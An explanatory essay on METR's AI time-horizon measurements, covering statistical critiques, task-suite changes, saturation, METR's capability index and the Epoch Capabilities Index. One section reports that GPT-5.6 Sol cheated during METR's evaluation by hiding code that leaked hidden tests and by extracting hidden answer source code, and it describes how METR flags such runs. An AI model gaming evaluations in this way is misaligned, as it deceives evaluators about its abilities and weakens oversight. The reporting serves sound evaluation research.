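*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so "80% success" could refer to a task of typical difficulty or one picked at random. Suppose a model has a 99% chance on half of all one-hour tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Its chance would be 91% on a task halfway between them in log-odds, but only about 75% on a random one-hour task. For the best model in the data, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while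 METR's figure was 42 minutes.

In the comments, METR researchers pointed out that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because it uses every attempt at every task of a given length. The post's author conceded that METR's figure wasn't the "typical" one. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model that separated timed tasks from those with guessed lengths. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, and he suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in the guessed lengths as real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, but competent analysts still produced estimates for random tasks that were more than a factor of ten apart. The two definitions agree at 50%, which is a good reason to prefer the 50% horizon for comparing models, even though 80% is closer to what a user would want.

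### What a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

A model with a one-day time horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job. The baseliners were new to each task, like freelancers or new hires, and an experienced employee gets far more done in the same hours. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none requires working with other people. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as irreversible mistakes or a changing environment. The tasks averaged 3.2, while they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional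 feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, though models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

METR doesn't count a long list of small jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The 50% in a time horizon describes a model's success rate across tasks of a given length, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it would probably help little with work that resembles the tasks it always failed.

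Kwa warns against assuming that people can hand a model all work shorter than its time horizon. Some work needs a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, especially if mistakes are hard to spot. And if a model with twice the horizon needs help half as often, each failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and got close to a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It went from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is almost 12 doublings. (The paper noted that growth might have been faster since 2024.)

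METR announced the work in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, predicting that within five years AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. It argued that this forecast could still be roughly right even with big measurement errors. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the predicted date would be off by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. METR therefore trusts the slope of the trend line much more than any single model's horizon. But this argument only covers errors that affect all models equally. If METR overestimated the human time for only the long tasks, the slope would also be wrong.

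In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or estimated length of 53 others. It also moved to different software for running the agents. This table compares the two versions:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
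| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Moving to the new task suite cut the measured time horizon of the November version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that version of GPT-4's on the old suite and is 59 times as long on the new one, so the gap widened from four doublings to nearly six. The measured growth rate for leading models since 2023 rose from about 4.6-fold a year on the old suite to 6.9-fold on the new one.

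METR attributes most of this to the changed tasks and to chance differences between runs, with a smaller contribution from the new software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new figures mostly fall within the old error bars. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is only weak reassurance because METR reused the old estimates for the three oldest models.

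It is more worrying that METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Researchers' estimates therefore largely set the top of the scale, which matters most for the newest models. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original scale also had only 14 tasks with estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range that the leading models moved through in 2025.

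The data also don't settle the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results and found that they fit about equally well. The 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in September 2028 on average if growth is steadily exponential, and in November 2027 if growth accelerates. For a horizon of 125 years, the gap between the two forecasts grows to about two and a half years.

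### How much the analysis matters

In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by as much as a fifth or so. Barry then examined which other choices could move the results, as he explains for METR. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the closest to running out of hard tasks. (METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.)

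| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All models share one slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

In a thought experiment about the curve, Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The imaginary model is at least as good as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine.

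This happens because of how the logistic curve treats failures on very easy tasks. A steep curve might predict 99.9% success on a ten-second task, which gives a failure there a probability of only one in a thousand. A flatter curve that predicts 98% gives the same failure a probability of one in fifty, so it fits that result better, and the fitted curve comes out flatter. But a flatter curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures on very easy tasks, the curve can be steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter length. The imaginary model's 80% horizon does improve, from 70 minutes to over two hours.

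Careless mistakes on trivial tasks can lengthen a model's headline horizon. This is a more basic problem than uneven spacing on the scale, because a model could rank above another that does at least as well on every task. But only Opus 4.6's result changed much in this test. Giving all models the same slope reduces the problem, and it also best predicted results on unseen families of tasks.

Barry's other curves had fatter tails or no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

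He is least sure about errors in task lengths. He calculates that 80% of individual baseline times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Because the data are this noisy, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, and a model can get credit for a 20-hour task by completing one that really takes eight hours.

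To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, he added more noise, saw the horizons grow, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours, a simpler step, cut recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. If he is right, the drop shows that a few tasks can move a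 horizon by hours.

The gap between the highest and lowest figures in the table is a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress at the rate in Time Horizon 1.1. That is small compared with growth since 2019, but it matters much more for the latest part of the trend. Correcting for noise barely changes 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, so the corrections would make the most recent growth look slower. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in either direction.

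### Are longer tasks harder?

The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises. The relationship is close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

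The time people spend getting started may be part of the explanation. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task can therefore be only slightly harder than a three-minute one.

A change that makes a task take people longer can make it easier for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that asks for a fact from "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. They scrambled the file and folder names and removed the report's name from the question. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was named "ARA report", and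 guessed. In the modified version, it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple reason why task length should matter. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the horizon would then mean halving the failure rate per minute.

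This model predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 would be nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes. Later analyses also found that success falls off more slowly than a constant failure rate implies, and Ord dropped the hypothesis for that reason, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). The slower decline could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. It could also arise if every task had its own constant failure rate and the rates differed from task to task. Success rates across tasks of different lengths can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need to look at repeated runs or at where in a task agents go wrong.

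### Horizons for other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR applied the method to other areas, using published scores from nine benchmarks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found that the best models of that time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, maths contests and programming, and that these horizons were doubling every two to six months.

Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. One reason may be clumsy mouse control, which was blamed for 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, though METR measured it by a different method, based on how far the cars went between failures. Kwa later estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about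 two minutes.

A "12-hour time horizon" means little unless the kind of task is specified. METR expects horizons across economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Many of these estimates are rough. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as quickly as it does on METR's own tasks. METR had no recorded times for its maths contest, so Kwa, who had taken the contest several times at school, estimated how long each question should take. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that still only a small set of benchmarks report how long people take.

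The method fails completely in some areas. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because the length of a video has little to do with how hard the questions are. The method also fails on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, where o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

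METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to METR's own tasks, but all the benchmarks use human time as their scale. If that scale distorts measured progress in the same way in every area, it could produce exponential growth in all of them.

### Does human time exaggerate progress?

Measuring models by human working time may well turn steady gains in ability into exponential growth in the time horizon. Suppose each step up in difficulty triples the time a task takes people, so that tasks at four successive levels take 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 90 minutes and 4.5 hours. A model that gains one level of ability every year would triple its time horizon every year, because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty.

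METR's equation fits this reading just as well. Log h represents ability in the equation, and it has risen in roughly a straight line. Plotting h instead changes the scale but keeps the models in the same order, so the test results can't be used to choose between the two versions.

Some evidence suggests that human times do behave this way. One person can take several times as long as another on the same task, and METR's maintainers were up to 18 times faster than its contractors. Few people would call the maintainers 18 times better as programmers, especially since much of the difference came from knowing the code.

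Treating minutes as equal units of ability also implies that a single new version added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. After the March 2026 correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Measured in doublings, the increase is 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Even allowing for the wide error bars on both models, the description in doublings is much easier to believe.

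The best reply is that employers pay programmers for their time, so an agent that can complete a 12-hour task replaces seven more hours of paid work than one that can complete a 5-hour task. For anyone interested in the economic effects of AI, hours are then the right unit and the exponential growth is real.

This reply works, but it changes the target from ability to the amount of labour that AI could replace. The time horizon measures that only loosely, because it is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It doesn't account for how many such tasks an employer has, what a failure costs, or how long someone needs to check the result. Kwa says that to estimate from time horizons how much AI speeds up research, METR would have to record how long people spend writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

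Logarithms don't produce a true interval scale of ability either. Because of the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found, one doubling can be much easier than another, at least by their statistical measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues also point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can, at a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon, because no task would be too long for it. As a model approached that level, its horizon would rise without limit on a logarithmic chart as well as an ordinary one, even if its last improvements were no bigger than the ones before.

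## METR's new measurements after its tasks became too easy

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to measure it. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which is less than twice a 16-hour horizon. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

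### The top of the old scale

The estimates had already become imprecise. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because METR has plenty of shorter tasks to rule out a low horizon but very few long ones to rule out a high one. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate METR measured on this suite.

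METR thought 19 of the suite's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours (the whole suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, including four reliably, leaving only five that it never solved.

In January Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this was much too low. Agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people would have expected from agents with a 12-hour horizon. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, so they are weak evidence about long tasks in general.

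### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, Sol put hidden code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

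Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted those runs:

| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

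A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of its runs at one-hour tasks, and METR also runs it 60 times on 16-hour tasks. It solves the task honestly in 27 of those runs, fails in 15, and cheats its way to a pass in the other 18. We can then draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates:

| The 18 cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
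|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 27 of 60 (45%) | 13 hours |
| Left out | 27 of 42 (64%) | 44 hours |
| Count as successes | 45 of 60 (75%) | 256 hours |

On METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. In the last row, success falls from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) at one hour to 75% (odds of 3 to 1) at 16 hours. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so these four doublings halve the log-odds. Another four would bring the odds to even, which puts the horizon at 256 hours. In the first row, success is already below 50% at 16 hours, so it crosses 50% between two lengths that METR has tested.

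Once the crossing is beyond the longest tasks, small differences in the data have large effects on the estimated horizon. If the model passed 80% of the 16-hour runs instead of 75%, its horizon would rise from 256 hours to about 1,800. Part of this change comes from giving every model its own slope. If we keep the slope from the first row, a 75% success rate on the 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of only 57 hours.

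Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in every run of them. If a model tends to cheat when an honest attempt isn't working, this exclusion also removes many runs that would otherwise have been failures.

Counting cheating as failure seems the most defensible rule, because a stolen answer is no evidence that the model can do the work. But the model might have been able to do the work without cheating, so 11.3 hours could be well below what Sol would achieve if it had to follow the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the figure, taken at face value, puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

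The figure could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff look for others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators using the same tasks could therefore get different horizons for the same model if they worded the rules differently.

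METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to make a safety judgement without a good measurement. But having used the trend to interpret Sol's result, METR can't then use Sol as independent evidence for the trend. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it understood their review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

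When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes gaps in general to limited capacity, but it also publishes only estimates it is confident in. If models near the ceiling of its tasks are harder to measure, they are more likely to be missing, and the latest part of the trend then depends on the models that were easier to test.

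### More information from the same tasks

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder tasks, but Hu (2026) argues in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that they often throw away information they already have. Hu rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of the saturation came from scoring each run only as a pass or a fail.

ALE-Bench, for example, consists of contest problems on which an agent can keep improving its score. The contest scores separate the top ten agents, but if a run instead passes whenever it beats the median human, all ten tie, even though nearly half the runs beat that human. A higher pass mark would separate them only until they cleared it too. Hu also reran part of Terminal-Bench and found that models with the same pass rate could differ more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests did not measure.

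Some of METR's own tasks have this problem. RE-Bench produces numerical scores, but an agent that far exceeds METR's pass mark gets the same pass as one that barely reaches it. Opus 4.6 passed four of the seven tasks in all or nearly all of its runs, so the pass rate on those tasks could hardly rise.

Hu proposes a score based on the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's result and fixed, dated reference results. The score has upper and lower limits, and cost is reported separately. This should keep old tasks useful for longer where better results are possible, but a better result on an eight-hour problem doesn't show whether a model could handle a month-long one.

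### Longer tasks with estimated times

METR published the first results from its new, harder task suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that models would exceed a work week, about 40 hours, by the end of the year.

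Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, compared with about sevenfold on Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time fell 16%, from 131 days to about 110. That might be a real acceleration, but chance and the different tasks could easily explain most of it, as they did when the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 cut the measured doubling time by 21%.

Results from the old and new suites seem roughly consistent. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings, or just over six months at the new rate, and GPT-6 Astra came out between four and eight months after Opus 4.6. This is only a rough check, because Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours and the 40 hours is a round figure based on "about a work week".

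The human times are a bigger concern because, as Faisal notes, most of those in the new suite are estimates, probably because timing people takes so much work. If half of all attempts succeed, roughly as in METR's original study, getting three successful times for one 40-hour task would take about six people and up to 240 hours of skilled work. People would probably fail more often on tasks this long, so even more attempts would be needed.

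Errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time as well as the horizons. Suppose the researchers estimate a 10-hour task correctly but think a 20-hour task takes 40 hours. If the true horizon doubled from 10 to 20 hours, METR would record two doublings, and progress would look twice as fast.

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, even if it comes from a single attempt or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much this affects METR's chart. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

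A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the new growth rate, that is a little over four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This supports METR's view that the slope of its trend is more reliable than any single horizon. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would bias the slope. Stronger baseliners would finish the long tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, so the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it should. METR would have to release more data about its baseliners to settle this.

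Nguyen and Fithian, who found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, recommend publishing diagnostic plots of human time against difficulty for AI whenever a suite adds longer tasks. Most of the human times in TH2 are guesses, so such a plot would partly reflect how well researchers guess.

### A scale without human times

Kinniment and colleagues also report MCI, a capability index that METR fits to models' results. Such an index bases each task's difficulty on the models' successes and failures, whereas a time horizon uses how long the task takes humans.

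Suppose a model passes one task 73% of the time and another 50% of the time. On the standard logistic curve, the second task is one unit harder. This is true whether the second task would take a person an hour or a week, so nobody has to estimate how long it would take. When several models attempt overlapping sets of tasks, the fitting procedure calculates the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results.

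That makes a fitted index attractive for a suite in which most of the human times are guesses. If a researcher overestimates a task's length by a factor of four, the error makes the time horizon less accurate but doesn't affect an index fitted only to the models' results.

However, the units of such an index mean little by themselves. Readers have to translate a one-unit gain on a fitted scale back into success rates on particular tasks, whereas an employer can learn something about the size of a job from a figure like "forty hours".

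A fitted index can also run out of tasks of suitable difficulty. If a model passes every task, the data show only that its ability is above some level. If no model has ever passed a task, the data can't show whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard. Cheating is just as much of a problem, since somebody still has to decide whether each run in which a model cheated counts as a success. MCI and the time horizon can therefore help check each other's assumptions about difficulty, but any errors in the tasks or the scoring would affect both.

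### Tasks that need judgement

Developers have improved models' coding and maths largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. METR's older suites also relied on automatic checking, so they mostly measured the kind of work that this training improves most easily. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

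METR therefore added some tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

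The first task, designing evaluations, is unusually close to the work it is meant to represent, because it is part of real AI safety research and the graders could have used the results. The scores also depend heavily on the needs and tastes of one organisation, so other researchers might have found some designs useful that these graders did not. Scoring philosophical arguments seems less related to AI research, though researchers choosing between projects also have to judge arguments that nobody can test yet.

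The models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The staff still found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use.

The results don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly on work that needs judgement. They show that models are worse than people at these tasks, but the labels are an ordinal scale, so we can't calculate how many doublings lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above". In the same year, at the rate METR reports, the time horizon grew about tenfold. Nobody knows whether the improvement in evaluation design was larger or smaller than that.

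More judgement tasks would help, because METR has only a few. But Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to grade every result, and they may disagree or change their standards as they see better work.

Earlier in November, METR had published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This is compatible with the finding that models have poor judgement, because researchers can choose the projects and have models do much of the work.

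### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do on tasks that employees give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long.

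Naam inferred the horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR didn't measure them. The 80% success rate also makes the result very sensitive to bad tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect model couldn't exceed 80% at any task length. If only a tenth were, a model with the same slope as Opus 4.6 would lose about two-thirds of its 80% horizon.

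The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, about a fifteenth of the work week that METR reports for the best models.

Much of the remaining gap could come from whose time each organisation counts. If OpenAI's figures assume someone who already knows the project, a task they put at two and a half hours might take one of METR's baseliners 12 to 45 hours, based on how much slower METR's contractors were than its maintainers. The two time horizons could then describe similar levels of ability.

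A difference in whose time is counted should produce a roughly constant gap, though, and Naam also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. This is the stronger part of his argument, because it suggests that some progress on checkable tasks isn't carrying over to real work. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's scale, and the tasks may have changed during that time. As models improve, employees are likely to give them harder work, which would hold down the success rate even among tasks of the same length.

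## Many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Like METR's MCI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI takes the scores that models have earned on dozens of benchmarks and fits one scale to all of them. Epoch can then compare two models released years apart, even if no single benchmark suits both. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, Epoch can combine so many kinds of test because it doesn't tie its scale to an outside quantity such as working time.

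### Three numbers behind every score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. They describe a model's score on a benchmark with this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination, and σ is the logistic function, as in METR's curve. This is the item response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

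The argument for the S-shaped curve is fairly informal. Ho and colleagues suppose that scores rise roughly linearly with capability, but that the line bends gradually at both ends, where a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy.

Item response theory normally uses individual answers, but only average scores are available for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues use averages. A benchmark's weight therefore depends on how its questions are grouped into scores. If its makers split it into two similar halves and published a score for each, it would count twice, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

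Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

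ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a much wider range.

### Joining models that share no test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a model released between them has taken both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
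| New model | not taken | 73% |

Let both slopes be 1 for now, and set the easy test's difficulty to zero. The old model's 27% on the easy test corresponds to log-odds of −1, so its capability is −1. The middle model's 88% on the same test puts it at 2. Its 12% on the hard test corresponds to −2, so the hard test's difficulty is two units above the model's capability, at 4. The new model's 73% on the hard test puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 5.

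The old and new models are therefore six units apart, although they share no test. The equation predicts that the old model would score under 1% on the hard test and that the new one would score over 99% on the easy test, so we would learn very little from running those tests.

Everything at the top of this scale depends on the middle model's results. If that model had scored 92% on the easy test instead of 88%, it would move up by nearly half a unit, and so would the hard test and the new model.

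The four scores also can't determine the hard test's slope. If that slope is 2, the test's difficulty is 3 and the new model's capability is 3.5, so its lead over the middle model falls from 3 units to 1.5. To determine the slope, we need another model's scores on both tests. Suppose that model scores 95% on the easy test. A score of 27% on the hard test would then mean the slope is 1, while 50% would mean it is 2.

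This is why the method needs many models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three scores or fewer. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

The fit also includes a small penalty for large values, called regularisation, which pulls estimates towards ordinary values. Without it, a model with a perfect score on every test it took would get an infinite capability estimate, because a higher capability would always bring the predicted score slightly closer to 100%.

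The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

### The current index

Epoch AI now fits the same equation with Bayesian statistics. This method uses the scores to find a range of plausible values for each number, rather than a single best value. Epoch publishes the average of a model's range as its ECI, along with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability if the equation is right.

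The new version also gives each benchmark its own noise level, because some produce more erratic results than others, and it expects less scatter as scores approach 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. This excludes models tested only on benchmarks that were far too easy or too hard for them. The new version starts by treating all capability and difficulty values within a very wide range as equally likely, but it pulls the slopes towards a typical value, much as the penalty did before.

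Epoch then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. The two anchor models have no error bars because their scores are fixed, and every other model's error bars describe its position relative to them.

ECI points are easier to interpret when converted back into benchmark scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI score of 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. On a benchmark where Fable 5.1 would score 50%, GPT-6 Astra's predicted score is 56% if the benchmark's slope is as shallow as WeirdML's and 65% if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's.

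*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index takes each model's best score on each benchmark across different settings, such as the amount of thinking the model does. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do at its best. But a model tested in ten settings has more chances of a lucky high score than one tested in two, so the index could overstate recent models' capabilities if evaluators test them in more settings.

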